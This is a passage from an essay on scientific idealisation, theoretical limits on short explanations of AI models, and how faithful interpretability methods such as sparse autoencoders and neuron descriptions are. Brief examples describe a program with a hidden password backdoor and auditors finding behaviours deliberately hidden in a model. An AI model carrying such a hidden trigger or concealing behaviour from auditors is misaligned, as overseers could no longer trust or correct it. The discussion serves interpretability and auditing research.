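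Potochnik can point out that B differs from gas to gas. At 300 K and 1 litre, for example, the ideal gas law overestimates the measured pressure of carbon dioxide by about 13% but underestimates that of helium by about 1%. The ideal gas law describes what the two gases have in common, and adding their individual corrections makes this harder to see. But the shared pattern is also the first term of the virial equation, so a patient reader could find it there, and the idealisation's contribution is to make it easier to find.

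### When is an idealisation safe?

Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, suggests reading an idealisation as a limit on where a law applies. The ideal gas law is exactly true of gases made of point masses that don't interact. On this reading, the law covers only those gases, so it isn't false when others depart from it. This removes the puzzle about useful falsehoods, but a chemist applying the law to carbon dioxide still has to know how close to that ideal the gas must be for the law to be useful.

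The chemist can find out by choosing an acceptable error and estimating the largest term that the simple law leaves out. For an error below 1%, B/V has to be smaller than 0.01. With the van der Waals values for carbon dioxide at 300 K, that means a volume of more than about 10 litres per mole, or a pressure below about 2.4 atmospheres. The ideal gas law is unsuitable at any pressure for predicting whether the gas will turn to liquid.

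A model that leaves out a varying factor can sometimes still be useful if we know the factor's range. Levins recalls that the founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments change. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effects will fall somewhere between those of constant selection at 0.001 and at 0.01. If selection at both ends of the range is strong enough to account for evolution, the variation doesn't change the answer. By 1966, biologists were asking how species evolve in changing environments, and assuming a constant environment would have removed what they wanted to study.

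Physicists can estimate the error in the ideal gas law because they have a better theory to compare it with. Levins had no such theory, so he compared several false models that made different simplifications. One had two distinct environments, another had a continuous range of them, and a third followed a single gene with two variants. All three implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", called a result robust when different models like these agreed on it.

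The lies do have to be independent. Levins's own counterexample starts from a standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the population size, r is its natural growth rate, and K is the number of animals the environment can support. The equation implies that when K fluctuates, species with a high r have smaller populations on average. Another model, with predators and prey and no fixed K, gave the same result. But in both models a high r also makes populations crash faster when they are too large, which nobody had intended and may not be true of real animals. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't share the assumption that produces it. Adding a constant rate of deaths from outside predators, p, can reverse the result. With K held steady, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so if p is 0.1, raising r from 0.5 to 1 raises the population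 from 80% to 90% of K.

Social scientists often can't calculate the missing terms or be sure that their models are independent. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, describe how comparing an idealised model with the real system can show what matters in that system, even if the model isn't close to the truth. According to the Modigliani–Miller theorem in economics, the value of a firm in a perfect market doesn't depend on how much of its funding is debt. The value of real firms does depend on it, so economists look for the reason in things that perfect markets lack, such as taxes. The theorem suggests where to look, but Sullivan and Khalifa reply that only data about real firms can show that their value depends on debt and that taxes are part of the reason.

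They make the same point about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of people on a grid and let each person move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own type. The grid ended up segregated, although nobody had demanded a segregated neighbourhood. Everyone in the model can move freely, whereas Baltimore once had laws that prohibited integration. Later researchers replaced Schelling's assumed preferences with the preferences residents reported in surveys, and found that these do contribute to segregation in American cities. If the surveys had shown that segregation came entirely from racist institutions and individual prejudice, Schelling's model would have been just as easy to follow but would not have identified a cause of segregation in any real city.

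## How short can a faithful account of an accurate model be?

An explanation of a neural network is a simplified model of the network, so like the ideal gas law, it can be useful even though it leaves things out. But a short explanation might not have to leave anything out. A network with billions of weights might follow an undiscovered rule that would fit on a page. Mathematicians can set some limits on when this is possible by measuring the length of a thing's shortest description.

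### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of digits, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. Most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the strings. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, the shortest program that prints the results will almost certainly be about 1,000 bits long, because it has to contain the results.

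The exact figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program in one language will run in another if a translator comes with it, and the translator has the same length whatever the program does, so mathematicians usually ignore this constant. That is reasonable when the complexity is billions of bits, but riskier when it is a few hundred.

The complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. A network with a billion weights that had learned only to add would have very low complexity, because a short addition program would give the same outputs. A model with many weights may therefore still have a short explanation.

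### Simpler explanations must differ somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function, g, that approximates the model, f. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" concerns explanations that are much simpler than the model. If

K(g) < K(f) − c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The proof is short. Suppose that f and g agree on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) cannot be greater than K(g). But we assumed that K(g) was smaller than K(f), which is a contradiction. (The argument works even if c is zero.)

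This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and it does not establish how often the two functions differ. Suppose a clinic's model uses the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, so there are about a billion possible completed forms. The model follows a short rule except on 1,000 forms scattered at random, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes about 21,500 bits, so an explanation that gives only the rule can be more than 20,000 bits simpler than the model while being wrong on fewer than one form in a million.

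The clinic could probably ignore those errors, but a bank might not be able to ignore even one that somebody had put there on purpose. For example, a lending program might follow its published rule except that it approves any application containing a secret password. An explanation that omitted the password would match the program on nearly every application but would not reveal the fraud.

Rao also gives a lower limit on the size of the error, but only for the input where the explanation does worst. The error there must be at least as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a yes-or-no model, this means at least one wrong answer, which the first theorem already established. A model that outputs probabilities has no smallest difference, so the limit is zero.

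Rao concludes from these results that no regulator can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error, arguing that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows. But the limit stays the same however wide the gap is, and the clinic example has a wide gap and very few errors. The conclusion holds only if a single wrong output counts as more than negligible error.

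Short explanations do much worse when a model has no pattern at all. An example is a table that gives a random yes or no for each of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. There are too few short explanations for any of them to match such a table closely, except by extraordinary luck. Rao concludes from this argument that even an explanation nearly as long as the table will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the entries wrong. That is too strong, because an explanation that listed 90% of the entries and guessed the rest would get only about 5% wrong. The argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or nearly 190,000 bits. However, a random table is a poor guide to accurate models, which predict well because they capture patterns.

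Rao describes a method that always gives an approximate explanation of a model whose outputs change gradually. It divides the range of each input into intervals and records one output for every combination. With ten intervals per input, a model with two inputs needs 100 entries, and one with six needs a million. This is often more than necessary, since a linear model with six inputs needs only seven numbers. The method also needs fewer entries when real cases cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Rao gives the example of data with 1,000 measurements that in practice vary in only about ten independent ways. Even then, ten intervals for each way would require ten billion entries.

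Restricting an explanation to cases similar to a particular one can make it even shorter. For any given length, the best explanation of a small region is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the whole model. Rao also argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the region's size. The proof is sound where a single number is accurate enough for the whole region. Suppose a flu model's risk never changes by more than ten percentage points per degree of temperature. If the risk at 38°C is 30%, then "about 30%" is correct to within one point for otherwise identical patients between 37.9°C and 38.1°C. A larger region may need different numbers in different places, and the proof doesn't count the space needed to store them. Telling a patient "about 30%" also doesn't explain why the risk is 30%.

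### Adding the world

Rao's first theorem compares the explanation only with the model, so it holds however badly the model predicts the world. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) also consider how well the model predicts. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation.

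Suzuki and Wang use chatbots to illustrate how any three of these four properties can occur together: a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and a faithful explanation. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and faithful explanation but performs badly. A chatbot that only has to repeat the user's words can do so perfectly and still have a short explanation, because the task is simple. The source code and weights of a capable chatbot explain its behaviour completely, but nobody can read them all. Ordinary explanations of capable chatbots are readable but incomplete.

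Interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a substitute. They argue that people cannot interpret an explanation that is too long to read or remember. At an average speed of 238 words a minute, someone reading day and night would read about four billion bits of text in a year. The weights of a small language model with seven billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, would take that reader seven years. The world record for memorising π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

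They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output of the model, to any desired precision. The explanation can be in English if the program can interpret it. This definition covers only outputs, but the theorem also applies to the model's internal workings if one counts the internal values as outputs. A completely faithful explanation could replace the model, since it gives the same predictions. So an accurate model has a short, completely faithful explanation only if some equally accurate model is short.

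To measure performance, Suzuki and Wang use the model's surprise at the output that actually occurs. If the model gave that output a probability of 1/2, the surprise is one bit, and if it gave it 1/1,024, the surprise is ten bits. In general, the surprise is −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to output y after input x. The complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x. If the explanation is ℓ bits long, the theorem is

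−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − constant

The constant is the same for every model, input and output. The inequality also holds for averages over many inputs.

The proof uses the model as a codebook. Each possible output gets its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the output's probability. A binary fraction can pick out any stretch, and a longer stretch needs fewer digits. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about ten digits, plus a few to ensure that the fraction falls inside the right stretch. Someone who has the explanation can calculate where the stretches are, so the explanation and these digits are enough to recover the output. Combined with a fixed decoding program, they form a program that prints y, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest program that prints y. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where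 the explanation ends and the digits begin.

Suppose an output has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gave it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The surprise is 10 bits, so ignoring the constant,

ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ 990

The explanation must then be about 970 bits long, because the logarithmic term adds about 20 bits. A much worse model that gave the output a probability of only 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ could have an explanation about 383 bits long.

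But 970 bits is only about 140 characters of plain text, which anyone can read. The limit matters more when one explanation has to cover many inputs, which we can treat as one long input. Suppose a chatbot can give the phone numbers of a million people, each seven random digits long, and assigns a probability of 1/2 to the correct number for each person. Each number has a complexity of about 23 bits and a surprise of one bit, so explaining the answer for one person takes only a few characters. A completely faithful explanation for all million people needs at least 22 million bits, which is over three million characters, or about two days of non-stop reading.

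"It has memorised the phone book" is much shorter and may be all that a user wants to know. If the program that interprets explanations has no phone book, it can't work out the numbers from this sentence, so the sentence isn't completely faithful. If the program contains the phone book, the sentence can be completely faithful. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the constant depends on the length of that program and is then too large for the theorem to set any limit. People also bring a great deal of knowledge to an explanation, so the theorem is most informative about things that the reader doesn't already know.

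### Coin flips and predictable complexity

Fair coin flips show that a complex environment does not always require a long explanation. A typical sequence of 1,000 flips has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The model that predicts the flips best on average gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its surprise at any sequence is also 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore sets no useful lower limit on the explanation's length. "Each sequence is equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation of this model.

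This doesn't contradict Suzuki and Wang, because they require a good model to have low surprise, not the lowest possible surprise. But their four-part summary needs careful reading, because randomness that no model can predict makes the environment complex without making the explanation longer. They also discuss the opposite extreme, a task whose answer is always the same long, patternless string. A perfect model of that task has no surprise, so a completely faithful explanation has to contain essentially the whole string. The limit forces an explanation to be long only when the outputs are complex and the model can still predict them.

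Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* describes the same trade-off between surprise and length. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, a program for a fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/64, or six bits of surprise. A program that predicts the sequence with certainty removes that surprise but has to store six extra bits, so the total stays the same. If the coin instead alternated between heads and tails for 1,000 flips, a short rule would remove about 1,000 bits of surprise and add far fewer bits to the program.

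A short explanation of an accurate model is therefore possible when the predictable part of the world follows a short rule, such as Kepler's laws, even if the rest is noisy. Suzuki and Wang accept that their theorem would not be a problem if a short program could reproduce the true relation between inputs and outputs. They doubt that language has such a program, because computers could not generate text well until very large models arrived. This is some evidence, but a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. Suzuki and Wang call their view a hypothesis that no calculation can confirm.

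Even when the exact truth is complicated, a simple model can predict almost as well as possible. Suzuki and Wang prove this with an artificial world in which the probabilities of outputs follow a short formula, except that one output is slightly more likely than the formula implies and another is slightly less likely. The first has a long, random name, so an exact description of the world must also be long. But these differences can be as small as one likes, so a model that ignores them loses almost no predictive accuracy. Leaving salt out of the blood pressure equation had a similar effect.

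### What remains possible

Suzuki and Wang concede that they studied only complete faithfulness. Their theorem doesn't apply to an explanation that misstates even one probability by a tiny amount. They recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. Rao similarly objects to rules that demand "full explainability" without specifying an acceptable error. This seems sensible, but a regulator would also want to know how faithful a one-page explanation can be, which researchers have to measure.

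No one can calculate the limit for a real chatbot either, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that searched for the first string with a complexity above some enormous number and printed it. With a large enough number, this second program would be shorter than the shortest program that prints that string, which is impossible. People can show that a string's complexity is low by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is high. The theorem therefore establishes only that a chatbot would have no page-long complete explanation if it predicted well enough in a sufficiently complex world, not that a particular chatbot has none.

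Suzuki and Wang also treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. The rules of chess, for example, are short, so a short program could play perfectly by examining every continuation to the end of the game. But no computer could finish the search, and someone who had read the program would still not know which move to make in most positions. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time, which Suzuki and Wang acknowledge as another limitation.

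An explanation that people find easy may need a much longer program than one they find hard to learn. Yudkowsky compares explaining lightning as the work of Thor, an angry god, with explaining it by Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. "Thor did it" takes a few words, whereas explaining Maxwell's equations to someone who knows no calculus takes a long time. Yet a program that simulates the equations is far shorter than one that simulates a mind capable of anger. Anger seems simple only because people already have the brain circuits for it, so a speaker can refer to it with one word.

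The number of words in an explanation is a poor measure of its complexity. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the explanation that the lady down the street is a witch and "she did it". Replacing that sentence with one made-up word would not make the idea simpler, because the speaker would first have to explain the word. The explanation also doesn't shorten the description of what happened, since someone who says the witch made the sequence 0101010101 appear still has to list the sequence.

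A listener who already knows about human minds needs little extra information to imagine Thor's, as in the case of the program that contains a phone book. But the listener would still need to know how Thor's anger produces lightning, and when and where it strikes, and mentioning Thor doesn't provide that information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two other kinds of simplicity. Elegance is the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and parsimony is the number of kinds of things the theory posits. Kolmogorov complexity is closer to elegance. Elegance and parsimony can conflict, as when the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new kind of particle in 1930, now called the neutrino, to preserve the law of conservation of energy. Neither measures how easily a particular person can follow a theory. A physicist can read Maxwell's equations in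 a minute and a child can't, though the equations are the same length for both.

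## How faithful are readable accounts of large neural networks?

Researchers have to measure how faithful a readable explanation of a particular network is, because limits on length don't determine it. Before explaining a network by its workings, they also have to decide which parts to describe. In language models, many neurons (the network's individual units) seem to respond to unrelated things. Although neurons are the obvious parts to describe, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

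A popular explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. If that is right, researchers should look for these patterns.

### Rewriting a network's activity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for such patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as learning the approximation

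x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers that one layer produces at one point in a text. Each d is a fixed list of the same length, called a feature, and its z is how strongly that feature is present. In tests on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, x had 2,304 numbers and the SAE had 73,728 features, of which it used only 80 to 320 at a time.

Training adjusts the patterns so that the approximation is close while most z values stay at zero. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the SAE has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It could write the activity (2.1, 2.1) as 2.1 × (1, 0) + 2.1 × (0, 1), or as 3 × (0.7, 0.7). Training favours the second version because it uses only one feature.

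The features come without descriptions. To describe one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what those passages have in common. They then check how well a language model can use the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. This tests whether the description fits the feature, but not whether the network uses the feature.

To test the rewriting itself, researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, replace the layer's activity with the SAE's approximation, let the network finish, and measure how much worse it predicts the next word. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compare this damage with the damage from replacing the activity with zeros. For example, if a network's average error is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the approximation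 and 9.0 with zeros, the approximation adds 0.3 to the error and the zeros add 6.0. The approximation therefore does 0.3/6.0 = 5% of the damage and preserves 95% of the performance.

That score sounds better than it is, because it is measured against a network with a whole layer set to zero, which hardly works at all. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on an SAE's approximations in 2024, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A good overall score also doesn't show that every feature matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that some features help to rebuild the network's activity but may hardly affect what it does next. A researcher could get those features wrong and still score well.

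Features describe what is active in a layer, but not how they affect one another. In 2025 Anthropic used a related method to draw attribution graphs, which trace these influences from the prompt to the answer. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer, Austin. When they swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also relied on their own judgment of what was satisfying, and people's sense of having understood something is not very reliable.

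### Readable features in random networks

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activity from features they chose. Each example was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave four kinds of SAE the right number of features to look for.

In the more realistic version, some features were common and others rare. The SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three of the four kinds found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. Missing a feature that appears once in 100,000 examples barely raises an SAE's average error. But an investigator may care most about the rare features, such as one that responds to a secret password in a lending program.

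How many features an SAE finds depends heavily on its design, though. When all the features were equally common, TopK, the SAE that had done best, found 99.9% of them. It limits how many features can be active in each example. The other three SAEs found almost none, although they still accounted for about 67% of the variation.

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores could distinguish a trained network from one that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them, and tested the descriptions. In the larger models, descriptions for the random copies often scored about as well as those for the trained originals, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained model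 noise that represented the same word differently each time, and the descriptions scored little better than chance.

The random networks did contain features that could be described, such as one that responded to the word "trainers" and another that responded to "tasks". A random network treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. In trained networks, the features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the overall scores did not reflect this. Descriptions of the random networks may therefore be accurate about the activity while revealing nothing about learning. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can find more in a trained network than in a random one, but they object to treating a high score as proof that they have.

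Korznikov and colleagues instead randomized part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the patterns at random and trained the SAE only on when to use them. This version accounted for 58% of the variation in Gemma's activity, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. In a milder version, each pattern could change but had to stay close to its random starting point. That version accounted for 79%, and its descriptions scored 0.88, almost the same as the ordinary SAE's 0.90.

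They also tested whether the features could change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as the language spoken there. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.73, the milder version did as well, and the version with fixed random patterns scored about 0.6.

The milder version is only partly random. Its patterns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A pattern of length 1 can meet that condition and still contain a learned part of length 0.6, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The near-ties therefore show that scores on several standard tests barely change when researchers severely restrict what an SAE can learn, but not that random features are as good as learned ones.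 Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such findings to a famous neuroscience demonstration. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against definite alternatives. A network with random weights can supply one.

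### Many explanations of one network

Even an explanation that passes every test may have rivals that pass too. Consider a network that computes XOR, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. There is more than one way to work it out:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both formulas always give the right answer, but by different steps. When a and b are both true, both brackets are true in the first formula and false in the second. One would therefore expect a test of the network's internal steps to show which formula the network uses.

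In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections that runs from input to output. Many circuits reproduced the whole network's answers by themselves. They also found several consistent ways to assign logical roles to the neurons in a single circuit.

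They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the steps of each. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places in the network.

Two explanations can fit the same network for at least two reasons. The network might compute XOR by both methods and add the results, so that either half would be enough if a researcher silenced the other. The explanations are then compatible, and the complete account includes both. It is harder to choose between explanations when they interpret the same neuron's values differently. A neuron that adds a and b, each either 0 or 1, has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the researcher counts anything above 0 as true, and AND if only 2 counts as true. Requiring the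 neurons' roles to fit together rules out many such readings but, in the experiments, not all of them.

This resembles the Rashomon effect, except that several explanations fit one network instead of several models fitting one dataset. Conflicting explanations have also appeared outside such tiny examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations that both looked valid. Nobody can check every circuit in a large language model, so it is unclear how many rival explanations would fit one. A larger network has more parts that could fit a mistaken explanation, but it also allows more inputs and interventions for testing that explanation.

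Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. That seems right as long as the network stays within tested conditions. Under new conditions, two explanations that have always agreed might make different predictions.

Researchers call an algorithm an abstraction of a network if they can find a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. Most use linear maps, which only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if maps of any kind are allowed, then under reasonable assumptions any network can match any algorithm.

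The flu network roughly shows why. Suppose every patient's form produces a different pattern of activity in one of its layers. A complicated enough map could use the pattern to identify the form, then compute whatever values the algorithm would have calculated from it. The match would then depend on the map's calculations and reveal very little about the network's. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store concepts linearly. Without that assumption, researchers have no principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

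### Training networks to be readable

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by training networks that are easier to explain. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight acts as a missing connection, so each neuron could depend directly on only a few others.

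The researchers then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task. One task was to end quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and a later component copied the right kind to the end. Across their simple tasks, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

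For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, so a large sparse model could be both more capable and easier to read than a small one. But the researchers estimated that a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of equal ability. They had also not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times as many.

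So there is a measurable trade-off here, unlike in many tables of data. It is partly due to the computing resources needed, which better methods or hardware could reduce. The circuits also come from special models that few people would choose to use, although the researchers had some early success adapting the method to ordinary models.

### Were neurons readable all along?

A more hopeful possibility is that ordinary networks looked messy because researchers chose the wrong units or studied them badly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and traced circuits through the neurons. An account based on neurons has the advantage of using the network's own parts, so it has no reconstruction error.

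The boldest case for neurons is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks researchers misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean the network was storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

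The image classifier InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer design features meant to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

The essay gives preliminary figures for a language model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

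Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference, but the result also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats such cases as a single job with offshoots, while a stricter judge might count several. He acknowledges this and offers the percentages only as a rough guide.

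In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap look at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the authorship of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated.

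By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The measure might not count neurons that contributed unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, comes closer than either of these results to testing whether a written description of a neuron could replace the neuron. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each fragment of text to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The model's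 predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used them to predict when each neuron would be active. It distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

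The second result is much better evidence of faithfulness, because a description can repair damage only if it captures something the network uses. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description that named only the general topic might do well on it. Even 73% leaves a sizeable gap, and the errors could add up if a researcher replaced thousands of neurons together. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not work in those situations.

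*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from another group, measured how many neurons are needed in other models. The group tested 23 models, allowing the error to rise by 2.9% in each. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each fragment of text. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model produced one word. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, which the group plans to test separately.

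Another possibility is that superposition exists, but not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass their results, because compression is much more necessary there. Compressing everything, including the neurons, would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could interpret the neurons directly but would still have to disentangle the information passed between them.

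### Do complex systems have simple explanations?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They compare AI models to weather and brains, complex systems that scientists have not managed to explain by following every small part. A model can take up a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone could compress its workings into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also complain that years of well-funded research have produced little of practical value. They would rather work from the top down, finding patterns across a whole layer that correlate with a property such as honesty and using them to monitor or change the model's behaviour.

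The point about compression and the theorems on explanation length apply mainly to complete explanations. An investigator who asks why a model refused one request doesn't need an account of everything it knows. Complex systems can also have parts that are simple to explain. A doctor can understand how a heart valve works, and replace a faulty one, without a theory of the whole body. The evidence on neurons gives some reason to think language models have such parts too, though the figures for Gemma 3 support Hendrycks's doubts about explaining whole models.

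Working from the top down doesn't remove the problem of faithfulness either. Researchers who find a pattern that correlates with honesty still have to intervene on it and compare it with random patterns.

The complaint about usefulness is easier to test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Readable parts therefore already have some practical value, although a simpler tool may be better for a particular job.

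Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. This shift fits Hendrycks's view of priorities, but Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgent needs and don't imply that a full explanation is impossible.

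### Choosing between explanations

When several explanations fit the same network, researchers need another reason to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which they define as qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is how well an explanation fits the data researchers had when they devised it, and fruitfulness is how well it fits new data. In a good example of fruitfulness, a model used descriptions from Tigges and colleagues to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion text fragments.

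An explanation should also be hard to vary, so that people can't rescue it from every failure with another exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E as

log Acc(E) − k(E)

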